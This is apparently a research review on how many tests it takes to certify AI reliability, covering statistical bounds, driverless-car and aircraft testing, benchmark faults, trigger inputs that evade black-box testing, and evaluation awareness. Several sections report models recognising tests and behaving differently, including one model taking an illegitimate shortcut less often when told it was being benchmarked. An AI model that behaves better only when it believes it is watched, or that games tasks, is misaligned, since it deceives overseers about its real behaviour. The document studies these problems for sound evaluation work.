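If no rule in the class is perfect, the learner can only approach the best one, with excess error of order √(d/m). By Hoeffding's bound, measuring accuracy to within ε takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². When ε is as small as the excess error, that number is again of order m/d.

For example, with d = 1,000 and a million training examples, the error rate is about 0.1% and the tester needs about 3,000 clean tests. Ten times as much training data lowers the error rate to 0.01% and raises the number of tests to about 30,000. If d also grows tenfold, the error rate stays at 0.1% and 3,000 tests are still enough. So the number of tests stays constant if the class grows in proportion to the training data, and grows in proportion to the data if the class is fixed, although the test set remains much smaller than the training set.

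For a network of fixed size, training data grow in proportion to compute, so this calculation corresponds to a = 1. Under the Chinchilla recipe, d and m grow together, so a = 0. But the bounds then also imply that larger models are no more accurate than smaller ones, when in practice they are more accurate.

VC bounds are a poor guide to large networks partly because the error bounds they give are too high. Under the same recipe, a yes-or-no network with N 16-bit parameters has 20N training tokens and a VC dimension of up to 16N. Even if each token counted as a separate example, d/m, the ratio of VC dimension to training examples, could be as high as 0.8. An error bound of 80% guarantees nothing useful, since tossing a coin gives an error rate of 50%.

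The bounds also have to hold for the least favourable data and for any rule in the class that fits the training examples. Real data are highly structured, and training finds some rules much more readily than others. Levi analyses a linear model that can be solved mathematically. When the model has fewer training examples than parameters, its squared error still falls as a power of m, with an exponent that depends on how concentrated the data's variation is in a few directions. The error then peaks when the numbers of examples and parameters are about equal. It falls as d/m, as in the textbook calculation, only when examples far outnumber parameters.

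Real networks do better than the bounds guarantee, so m/d probably understates the testing they need. If a network's true error rate is a hundredth of d/m, certifying it at that rate takes a hundred times as many clean tests as certifying it at d/m.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as aircraft controls, whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission may have to be no more than one in a billion. At that rate, a single copy of the software would run for about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

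Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to avoid such long tests. One is to extrapolate from how much a program's reliability improves as programmers fix bugs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Newer methods for forecasting rare failures of AI models without observing them also extrapolate.

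The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But no feasible test can show that failures are independent at such low rates, and experiments with less reliable programs suggest that they aren't. In one that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

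Language models share failures too, so testers can conclude less when several models agree. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions in groups of four close variants. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant at least once. That variant accounted for 78 failed runs, and the other three for 11 combined.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level. The standard also recognises that ultra-high reliability, where failures are very rare, is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

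*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applies the zero-failure rule to cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so showing the same for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury.

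These distances are minimums, because they assume that nothing goes wrong. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. If they were 5% safer, they would have to drive 215 billion miles.

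Driverless cars have since covered enough distance to settle some of these questions. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's driverless taxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles. At the 2013 death rate for human drivers, one would expect only about half a death over that distance, far too few to show whether the cars also reduce deaths.

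*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports Waymo's later figure of 271 million driverless miles. That is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's simplest calculation, but it would support the claim about deaths only if there had been no deaths. Waymo has carried the public in driverless cars since 2020, so much of this evidence came after release, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what testing could show before it.

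### Consistency and faulty answer keys

Single-try accuracy can hide failures that matter to someone who uses a model repeatedly. Kelly and colleagues ran each model six times on every question and estimated how often it would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged only 85.8% on this stricter measure. Gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

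If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent from run to run, an accuracy of 97.8% would have given it about a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in all 16 runs. The actual rate was 92.4%, because the model usually got each question right every time or wrong every time. With such a model, a tester learns little more from 16 runs on four questions than from four runs, and new questions are much more informative than repeated runs.

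Other models were less consistent. On average across all 18, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from questions that a model answered correctly in some runs but not in others. Srivastava found a similar pattern in agents. The best one completed 67% of tasks on a single attempt but only 38% on all five attempts, even with settings meant to remove randomness. Repeated runs can reveal such failures, though each extra run of an agent adds noticeably to the cost.

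Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of their calibration models had failed it, so their error rates don't apply to everyday use. Choosing questions this way finds weaknesses efficiently, but even a perfect score would not establish a particular error rate on ordinary queries. People working alone with pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly; Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the other variants.

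To certify a very low error rate, testers also need an answer key with even fewer errors. If 1% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model has only about a 5% chance of passing a 299-question test that allows no errors. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, examined samples from 15 older benchmarks where many people assumed that models' remaining errors came only from faulty questions. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every case in which at least one model disagreed with the key. This method misses faulty questions on which every model agrees with the key, so the true number may be higher than they found.

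Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 bad questions and corrected one answer in a sample of 300 school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K. The average number of errors per model fell from 10.1 to 5.2, so faults in the benchmark had caused about half the errors. In SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, such faults had caused 77%. Almost every leading model of January 2025 still made genuine mistakes on most of the corrected benchmarks, and the faulty questions had made these mistakes hard to see.

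Vendrow and colleagues count a model as passing a benchmark if it gets every question right. Several models did so on a corrected set of 150 one-step arithmetic problems. But by the zero-failure rule, 150 correct answers show only that a model's error rate on such problems is below about 2%.

Certifying lower error rates takes more questions and more careful checking of each one. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 groups of questions that people had found easy and discarded 115 of them because of ambiguities, wrong answers or similar faults. They then had another AI model review the remaining answers that had been marked wrong. It flagged about 3% of them as possibly correct, or roughly 0.3% of all runs. That matters little for models that err on 2% of questions, but it is three times the total error rate of a model that is 99.9% accurate.

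## What if the model is used in settings unlike the test?

The sample sizes given so far apply only to the distribution that the test questions came from. Suppose a medical model is right in 99% of routine cases and 60% of rare-disease cases. If one test case in a hundred involves a rare disease, the model scores 98.6%. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have rare diseases, the same model is right in only 79.5% of cases. A larger test drawn from the same distribution would estimate the 98.6% more precisely, but that is still the wrong figure for the clinic. How a tester can address this depends on whether anyone knows in advance where people will use the model.

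### Certifying a list of known settings

Wu and colleagues ask how many questions it takes to certify a model's risk profile, which lists its average error in each of m settings. Each setting is a known probability distribution over questions and answers.

The obvious method is to run a separate test for each setting. By Hoeffding's bound and the union bound, testing m settings to within a tolerance of ε with confidence 1 − δ takes ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²) questions per setting. For ten settings, a tolerance of two percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 7,490 questions per setting, or about 75,000 in total. A single setting would need 4,612.

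If the settings have nothing in common, no method can do fundamentally better. Wu and colleagues prove that in the worst case the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to

$$\frac{m}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The proof uses m settings that each contain a single question. The model answers each question at random, with an error rate of either ½ + 2ε or ½ − 2ε, set by a separate coin toss. Any estimate within ε of the true error rate reveals how the coin landed. Answers to one question give no information about the others, so the tester needs on the order of 1/ε² runs for each question. Choosing questions based on earlier answers doesn't avoid this. Estimating only the error in the worst setting doesn't either, because any of the m settings could be the worst.

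### How overlap reduces the cost

Real settings usually have something in common, and a question that comes up in several of them is evidence about all of them. To use this, the tester draws every question from one shared pool with distribution q. The χ² divergence measures how badly the pool represents a setting with distribution p:

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_z q(z)\left(\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}-1\right)^2$$

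The ratio p(z)/q(z) is how many times more common question z is in the setting than in the pool. The divergence is the average squared distance of this ratio from 1, so it is zero if the pool matches the setting exactly. The *χ²-radius* V of a list of settings is the divergence of the worst-represented setting when the tester has chosen the best possible pool:

$$V=\min_q\ \max_i\ \chi^2(p_i\,\|\,q)$$

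Wu and colleagues prove that a number of questions on the order of

$$\frac{(1+V)\,\ln(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough to certify all m settings. The tester draws questions from the pool and records the model's error on each. To estimate the error in setting i, the tester multiplies each result by the weight pᵢ(z)/q(z). A question that is twice as common in the setting as in the pool counts double, and one that never arises there counts for nothing. The average of the weighted results is correct in expectation, because q(z) times the weight is pᵢ(z). This method is called *importance weighting*.

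Weighted results, however, vary more than ordinary ones. Their mean square can be as high as 1 + V, which is why that factor appears in the bound. A few questions with large weights could also distort a simple average, so the tester divides the results into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. With at least 8(1 + V)/ε² questions in a block, its average is off by more than ε with probability at most 1/8. The median is off by more than ε only if at least half the block averages are, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of blocks. A number of blocks proportional to ln(2m/δ) is therefore enough for all the settings at once.

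If four hospitals each treat a different one of four types of case, the best pool contains all four types equally. A hospital's own type then has weight 4 and the others have weight 0, so the divergence is ¼ × 3² + ¾ × 1² = 3 and 1 + V is 4. At the usual tolerance and confidence, Hoeffding's bound requires 6,344 relevant questions for each hospital. No question is relevant to more than one hospital, so the tester needs 25,376 in total.

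Suppose that the first hospital treats A and B equally often, the second B and C, the third C and D, and the fourth D and A. With the same pool, the weights are 2 and 0, the divergence is 1, and 1 + V is 2. Each question is relevant to two hospitals, so a test with 3,172 questions of each type gives every hospital its 6,344 relevant questions, and the total falls by half to 12,688.

The saving can be much larger. If a thousand hospitals each treat fifty of a hundred types of case, all equally often, 1 + V is still at most 2, and a shared pool needs about 26,500 questions, compared with 13 million for separate tests. The size of the pool still rises with the logarithm of m, and Wu and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general, even when V is at most 1.

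Partial overlap helps less as the list grows. If four fifths of each hospital's cases come from a shared mix and one fifth from a specialty that no other hospital treats, then 1 + V is (0.8 + 0.2√m)², which is about 2 for ten hospitals, 8 for a hundred and 51 for a thousand. For very long lists, 1 + V grows almost in proportion to m but stays well below it, because each specialty makes up only a fifth of a hospital's cases.

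The radius can also overstate the difficulty. Suppose certain questions make up one in a thousand of the questions in a setting but only one in a billion of those in the pool. They alone raise the divergence to about 1,000, yet they can change the setting's average error by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The proof that V is unavoidable therefore covers only tests with pools where such questions are not too rare.

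A manageable number of questions can still cover infinitely many settings if the settings vary smoothly. In one example from the same paper, each input is a string of k independent yes-or-no features, all with the same chance of being "yes", and settings differ only in that chance. The number of questions needed then grows roughly as √k, because a finite set of closely spaced settings can represent all the others.

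### Does more training widen the claim?

None of these formulas contains the model's size or training compute. The evaluation effort depends on how many settings the claim covers and how little they overlap.

However, developers train general-purpose models partly so that people can use them in more settings. Suppose, for illustration, that each fivefold increase in compute led a developer to make claims about twice as many unrelated settings. The number of test questions would then grow roughly as C^0.43, which at the current growth of compute means doubling every year and rising 32-fold in five years. The developer could instead certify a more capable model for only a few uses, although customers might then use it in settings that nobody has certified.

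Wu and colleagues assume that the evaluator knows every setting in full. The evaluator needs the probabilities pᵢ(z) to calculate the weights, and the guarantee doesn't cover any setting missing from the list.

### When nobody knows which inputs matter

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on certain inputs, called triggers. Triggers make up at most a share t of test inputs but at least a share u of the inputs the model receives in use. This could happen without bad intent, for example if engineers tested a self-driving car where it seldom snows and then sold it to someone who lives where it snows all winter.

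Let L be the difference between the model's average error on triggers and on other inputs. Suppose a tester draws n random test questions and uses the answers to estimate the model's error in use. Whatever the method of estimation, for either the safe model or the unsafe one the estimate misses on average by at least

$$\frac{uL}{4}(1-t)^n.$$

With probability at least (1 − t)^n, the test contains nothing that distinguishes the two models. The tester must then give the same estimate for both, although their true error rates differ by at least uL. If nt is at most 1/6, the estimate is off by at least 5uL/24 on average, or about a fifth of the difference the tester is trying to detect.

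If a test has 4,612 questions drawn from a distribution in which one in 50,000 is a trigger, the expected number of triggers in the test, nt, is about 0.09. If half the inputs in use are triggers and the model always fails on them, the test's estimate of accuracy in use is off by at least 11 percentage points on average. The same test measures accuracy on its own distribution to within two percentage points.

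More questions help once nt is no longer small. The zero-failure rule applies again, with the trigger probability t in place of the error rate, so for t = 0.001 about 3,000 random questions give a 95% chance of meeting a trigger. The test needs this many questions because the engineers don't know what to look for. If they already suspect that snow matters, they can test the car in snow.

Srivastava also considers testers who choose each question after seeing earlier answers. If the triggers are scattered at random, every new question has the same chance t of being one, so choosing carefully gives no advantage. But random triggers are as rare in use as in tests, and the guaranteed miss is only (tL/4)(1 − nt). With t = 0.001, that is less than 0.03 percentage points, which is negligible for average accuracy but could matter if a single failure is catastrophic.

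Srivastava needs a cryptographic assumption to show that triggers can be common in use and still escape a tester who chooses questions freely. Recognising a trigger must depend on a function that nobody can feasibly reverse without a secret key, and the inputs the model receives in use must come from someone who has the key. The bounds apply to worst-case models, and Srivastava notes that they don't imply ordinary trained models behave this way.

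### What access to the model's internals can add

A tester who can look inside the model may be able to tell when it is treating an input as a trigger. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Srivastava defines its quality, γ, as the share of triggers it flags plus the share of other inputs it clears, minus 1. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect probe gives 1. For any γ above 0, the stated requirement is

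$$n\ge\frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{12}{\delta}$$

inputs from use, and the same number of test examples. With a tolerance of two points and 95% confidence, that is about 247,000 of each for a perfect probe, and 385,000 for one that is right about 90% of triggers and 90% of other inputs. The rarity of triggers in the test does not appear in the formula.

The result assumes that the model has only two internal states, and that the tester knows the probe's accuracy and has a sample of inputs from real use. If the tester could also grade the model's answers to those inputs, 4,612 graded answers would be enough by Hoeffding's bound, without a probe. Internal access is therefore most useful when the tester can collect real inputs but cannot grade the answers.

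The formula also wrongly treats every test example as evidence about both states, when only examples with triggers show how badly the model does on them. If the test contains almost none, a probe can still show that triggers are common in use, but the tester has to find or build test cases with triggers to measure how the model performs when they appear.

### Do larger models recognise tests more often?

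A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. The absence of test-like signs could then act as a natural trigger, because inputs without those signs are rare in testing and common in use. Researchers measure evaluation awareness either by asking a model whether a conversation comes from a test or from real use, or by training a probe to tell the two apart. Most report the AUROC, the chance that a method rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

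Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used probes on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that models' recognition that they are being evaluated grows as a power of model size. But they excluded the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, because of earlier reports that Qwen had seen some benchmarks in training. They also had only two sizes of Llama 3.1, too few to show the shape of a trend within that family.

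In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used the same kind of probe and the same questions on six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2. The last column below gives each model's accuracy when asked directly, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
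| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |

Recognition has no steady trend with model size in Qwen 2.5 and falls as size increases in Gemma 2. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the questions. Chaudhary and colleagues tested Gemma 3 rather than Gemma 2, so both sets of measurements may be right, but together they rule out a single law for all model families.

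The broadest comparison of open models found that larger models were only slightly better at recognizing evaluations. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 models with up to 32 billion parameters to classify 500 conversations. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. A tenfold increase in parameters added only about 0.07 to AUROC. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family. If developers split compute growth evenly between model size and data, a tenfold increase in parameters takes nearly three years, so size alone would improve recognition slowly.

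Leading commercial models have become better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use in 746 records, and found AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. AUROCs rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic's models, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's. However, newer models differ from older ones in much more than size, and the scores also depend on the method of measurement. A poor choice of questions could lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08, more than the gain in OpenAI's family. The ranking of the models also changed depending on which model had written the real-use conversations.

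Other evidence also points to training methods. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) tracked two sizes of the open model Olmo 3 through its stages of training. Probes could already separate tests from real use after the initial training on text, did much better after fine-tuning on example responses, and changed little after that. In the South China Morning Post, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of US models within months.

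### What models recognise, and what they reveal

Some apparent recognition of tests is only sensitivity to format. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose, the best AUROC fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, close to guessing. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) examined the reasons six small models gave for their judgements. Format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons in models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but about 60% in those with 12 billion or slightly more. The larger models relied more on inferring a prompt's purpose and remembering benchmarks. A model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, but if the pattern holds, making a test look natural will do less to disguise it from larger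 models.

Testers also can't rely on models to mention that they have recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues found an internal signal of test recognition in all six models they studied, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of recognition. The strength of the signal on a given prompt was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites similar results for Claude Opus 4.6 from the UK AI Security Institute. The model identified 80% of tests, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

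If a model recognises 80% of test questions as tests, about 200 of every thousand still go unrecognised, so the test isn't blind in the way Srivastava's bound describes. But the average can still be badly wrong. Suppose that a model errs on 1% of the questions it recognises as tests and on 10% of all others, and that it never mistakes real use for a test. Its error rate would be 2.8% in testing and 10% in use, and more questions of the same kind would only make the 2.8% more precise. If recognition rose to 99%, a test would need about 300 questions to have a 95% chance of including even one that the model did not recognise.

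### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model's ability to recognise tests matters for certification only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on that is mixed. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different framings. Telling the models that someone would grade the response lowered compliance by 4.8 percentage points on average, but telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points. The framing had a statistically significant effect in 21 of 140 combinations of model and framing. Across their experiments, how well a model recognised tests was a poor predictor of most other measures of its behaviour.

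One of Anthropic's recent models shows a larger effect. In a LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) described a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

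Another LessWrong post, cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, draws on Anthropic's audits. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5, the model's internal activity linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results.

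A test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score. Telling it the test's correct purpose raised the score substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the score.

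This may explain the apparent conflict with the result for Fable 5.2, since the sentence in that experiment announced a test and said it measured behaviour. If a model's guess about the purpose drives the change, the error can go in either direction and may vary between tests, so a tester can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has begun to directly track the gap between tests and real use. If developers grade a random sample of real interactions, Hoeffding's bound applies again. But they can collect such a sample only once people are using the model, and the guarantee holds only as long as people keep using it in the same way.

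## Can tests show that a model is right on every input?

If a tester could certify that a model answers every possible input correctly, they wouldn't need to know in advance how people would use it. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should aim for this standard, which it calls *exact learning*, wherever a model has to reason from rules. In arithmetic or tax calculations, for example, the rules determine the right answer to every well-formed question, and one wrong step can invalidate a long chain of reasoning.

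György and colleagues consider the objection that existing methods are working. Developers keep finding mistakes and training them away, and models may become reliable enough in practice without ever being exact. They answer that people are giving models more freedom to act, and that even an unlikely mistake is unacceptable if it could lead to a catastrophe.

Random tests are a poor way to establish exact correctness. Suppose a model should check whether the first of two 32-bit numbers is at least as large as the second, but has learned to check whether it is strictly larger. It is wrong only when the numbers are equal, which happens in about one random pair in 4.3 billion. By the zero-failure rule, a tester needs almost 13 billion random pairs for a 95% chance of catching the mistake. Any pair of equal numbers would reveal it, but only a tester who suspects this mistake would think to try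 one. Checking every pair would take 1.8 × 10¹⁹ tests.

*Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) describes a network with a similar flaw. After training on 20-digit numbers, it solved over 99% of much longer random problems, but it typically failed when a carry ran through more than about 20 digits. In random binary sums, a carry runs for k digits with probability 2^(−k), or about one in a million for 20 digits, so random tests almost never include the cases the network gets wrong.

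### Errors hidden in a small circuit

A tester might hope to do better by choosing each question in the light of earlier answers, or by asking more questions than there are bits in the model's description. Wu and colleagues prove that neither is enough in general. They study Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates that turn n input bits into a yes or a no. Here "yes" marks an input on which a model fails, and the tester wants to estimate the number of failing inputs to within M. If the circuits may have more than a certain multiple of n gates, no tester who asks T questions can do this for every circuit with probability 2/3 when

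$$T\,(2M+1)\le 2^{\,n-2}.$$

The proof chooses the model by a coin toss. On heads the model never fails, and on tails it fails on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs that starts at a random place. As long as every answer is correct, the tester learns almost nothing about where a block might be, so T questions hit the block with probability at most T(2M + 1)/2^n, which is at most 1/4. If they all miss, the tester sees only correct answers and must give the same estimate of the number of failures whichever way the coin landed. No estimate is within M of both 0 and 2M + 1, so the tester fails with probability at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8.

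Wu and colleagues make the failing inputs consecutive so that a small circuit can recognise them by checking that the input is no lower than the start of the block and no higher than its end. For pairs of 32-bit numbers (n = 64), about 130 gates are enough, and fewer than 3,000 bits can describe their connections. Yet for M = 1,000, the theorem rules out every test with up to 2.3 quadrillion questions, or more than 700 billion for each bit of the description. The extra questions don't help because nearly every circuit of this kind would give the same correct answers to them.

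### How one extra component changes the certificate

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis show how much the difficulty depends on which other models the tester has to rule out. They measure the difficulty by the size of the smallest certificate. Learning theorists also call a certificate a *teaching set*, because a teacher could use its labelled examples to teach the function to a student who knows which class it belongs to.

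Two examples were enough to certify the rule "yes from 40 upward" on the numbers 1 to 100 when the only alternatives were other cutoffs. Suppose the class also contains 100 faulty copies of the rule, each wrong about a different number and right about the rest. Of these copies, testing 17 rules out only the one that is wrong about 17, so the certificate has to contain all 100 numbers. In general, if a class contains k faulty copies and no two fail on the same input, each example rules out at most one copy, so a certificate needs at least k examples.

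The same thing happens in circuits made of *threshold gates*. A threshold gate multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and outputs 1 if the total reaches a set level, much like a single artificial neuron. If the class contains only single gates with n inputs, certifying any one of them takes at least n + 1 examples. *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points* (2017) studies functions for which n + 1 are enough. For such a function with 20 inputs, 21 of the 1,048,576 possible input combinations are enough.

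Back de Luca and Fountoulakis then take a function that needs two gates and outputs yes if exactly one bit of the input is on or if all n are. Among circuits with at most two gates, the smallest certificate consists of all inputs with 0, 1, 2, n − 1 or n bits on. For n = 20, that is 232 examples. If the class also includes circuits with three gates, the certificate must contain all 1,048,576 inputs.

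The third gate can recognise one pattern of input bits. It adds the bits that should be on and subtracts those that should be off, so its total reaches the required level only if the whole pattern matches. A large weight on its connection to the output gate then overrides the rest of the circuit. The new circuit gives a fixed answer to inputs with that pattern and works as before on all others. If the pattern fixes t bits, there are 2^t possible patterns, each giving a different faulty copy. No input matches two patterns, so the certificate needs a separate example for each copy, or at least 2^t examples. When t = n, each pattern matches a single input.

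This construction works for every function that the smaller circuits can compute, as long as those circuits are allowed at least two layers. If each gate reads only two signals, recognising a pattern takes more gates, so the proved minimum number of tests grows more gradually. It doubles with every four extra gates until it reaches the total number of inputs.

A similar result holds for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers combine information from different positions in the input through components called attention heads. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove the result for numbers of limited precision and a simplified form of attention, in which each head averages only the positions with the highest score. They add one head to the last layer and six numbers to the network's internal record of each position. The new head gives its highest score to any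 position that doesn't match the pattern, so if there is even one mismatch, the head ignores every position that matches. If every position matches, the head sends a signal that overrides the output.

### An error rate or a number of errors

Allowing some errors can make certification much easier, but only if the tester limits the share of inputs that fail rather than their number. For a class H with |H| functions, a list of about

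$$\frac{\ln|H|}{\varepsilon}$$

examples can rule out every function that fails on more than a share ε of inputs. To build the list, the tester repeatedly picks an input on which at least a share ε of the remaining bad functions fail. Such an input always exists, because each bad function fails on more than that share of inputs. Every pick therefore shrinks the set of bad functions by at least a factor of 1 − ε.

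For a network with 205,000 parameters of 32 bits each, this gives about 450 million examples at an error rate of 1%. A fresh random test of one finished model needs only 299 examples. The longer list provides a stronger guarantee because it applies to every model in the class at once, so even a model trained on the list can't pass with an error rate above 1%.

With 64 input bits, however, a 1% error rate still allows 1.8 × 10¹⁷ wrong answers. If the tester allows at most 1,000 wrong answers, the construction with patterns shows that a certificate needs at least 2⁵³ examples, or about nine quadrillion. Allowing a billion wrong answers lowers the minimum only to 8.6 billion examples. Halving the permitted number of errors roughly doubles the minimum number of examples.

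### Errors in trained transformers

These theorems concern circuits and networks that someone could build, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked for similar errors in models produced by ordinary training. They trained small transformers, each with about 205,000 parameters, to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct. During training, the models also received the correct carries and column sums. For every pair of numbers, the data contained the right sum and all the wrong sums that differ from it in one bit.

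A model qualified for the experiment only if it made no errors on two fixed checks. At 10 bits, each check covered 20,000 pairs of numbers, or 240,000 examples. The researchers then tested 150 qualifying models at each of three bit lengths on a quarter of all pairs, kept out of training.

| Bits per number | Test examples | Models with errors (of 150) | Median errors per faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
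| 8 | 163,840 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3,145,728 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 58,720,256 | 44 | 15.5 |

No two of the ten faulty 10-bit models failed on the same test example. At 12 bits, 40 of the 44 faulty models had no errors in common with one another. An example that exposed one faulty model therefore usually did not expose the others, much as in the construction with patterns.

Ten well-chosen examples are enough to expose all ten faulty 10-bit models, but choosing them requires knowing where the errors are. If examples are drawn at random from the test set, a 95% chance of exposing all ten models requires 3,010,601 examples, almost 96% of the set. This figure is so high mainly because one model makes only one error. The median number of errors is five, and for a model with that many, about 1.4 million random examples give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

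A tester who knows something about addition can improve on choosing inputs at random. At 10 bits, 72 examples were misjudged by at least one model, and 65 of them showed either a correct sum or a sum with one of its three highest bits changed. Examples of these two kinds make up only a third of the test set. But some faulty models made only one error on such examples, and one faulty 12-bit model made none.

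These models are excellent by most standards. Five errors in 3.1 million examples is an error rate of about 0.00016%, far below what most benchmarks could detect. The 140 models with no errors at 10 bits may be exactly right, but the test doesn't establish this because it left out most of the possible wrong sums.

### Does the barrier rise with training compute?

The difficulty already appears in circuits with three gates and in transformers hundreds of thousands of times smaller than Chinchilla, so it doesn't start low and rise steadily with training compute. A list of all possible inputs is always a certificate, so a certificate never needs more examples than there are inputs. In the circuit example, adding the third gate makes every input necessary, and a larger network with the same inputs can't require more.

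Longer inputs raise the effort of exhaustive testing, because each additional bit doubles the number of possible inputs. If testers matched a thousandfold increase in training compute with a thousand times as many examples, they could exhaustively test inputs only about ten bits longer. In the experiment with transformers, the number of faulty models rose from 1 to 44 as the inputs grew longer, while the number of parameters barely changed. The number of fixed checks grew much more slowly than the number of possible sums, so the checks covered a shrinking share of the sums.

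### When the alternatives are easy to tell apart

Some large classes of functions are easy to certify. A *parity function* computes whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. There are 2^n such functions on n bits, one for each choice of bits, but Wu and colleagues point out that any two of them disagree on exactly half of all inputs. A random input therefore has a 50% chance of exposing a wrong parity function, and twenty random inputs will all miss it only about one time in a million.

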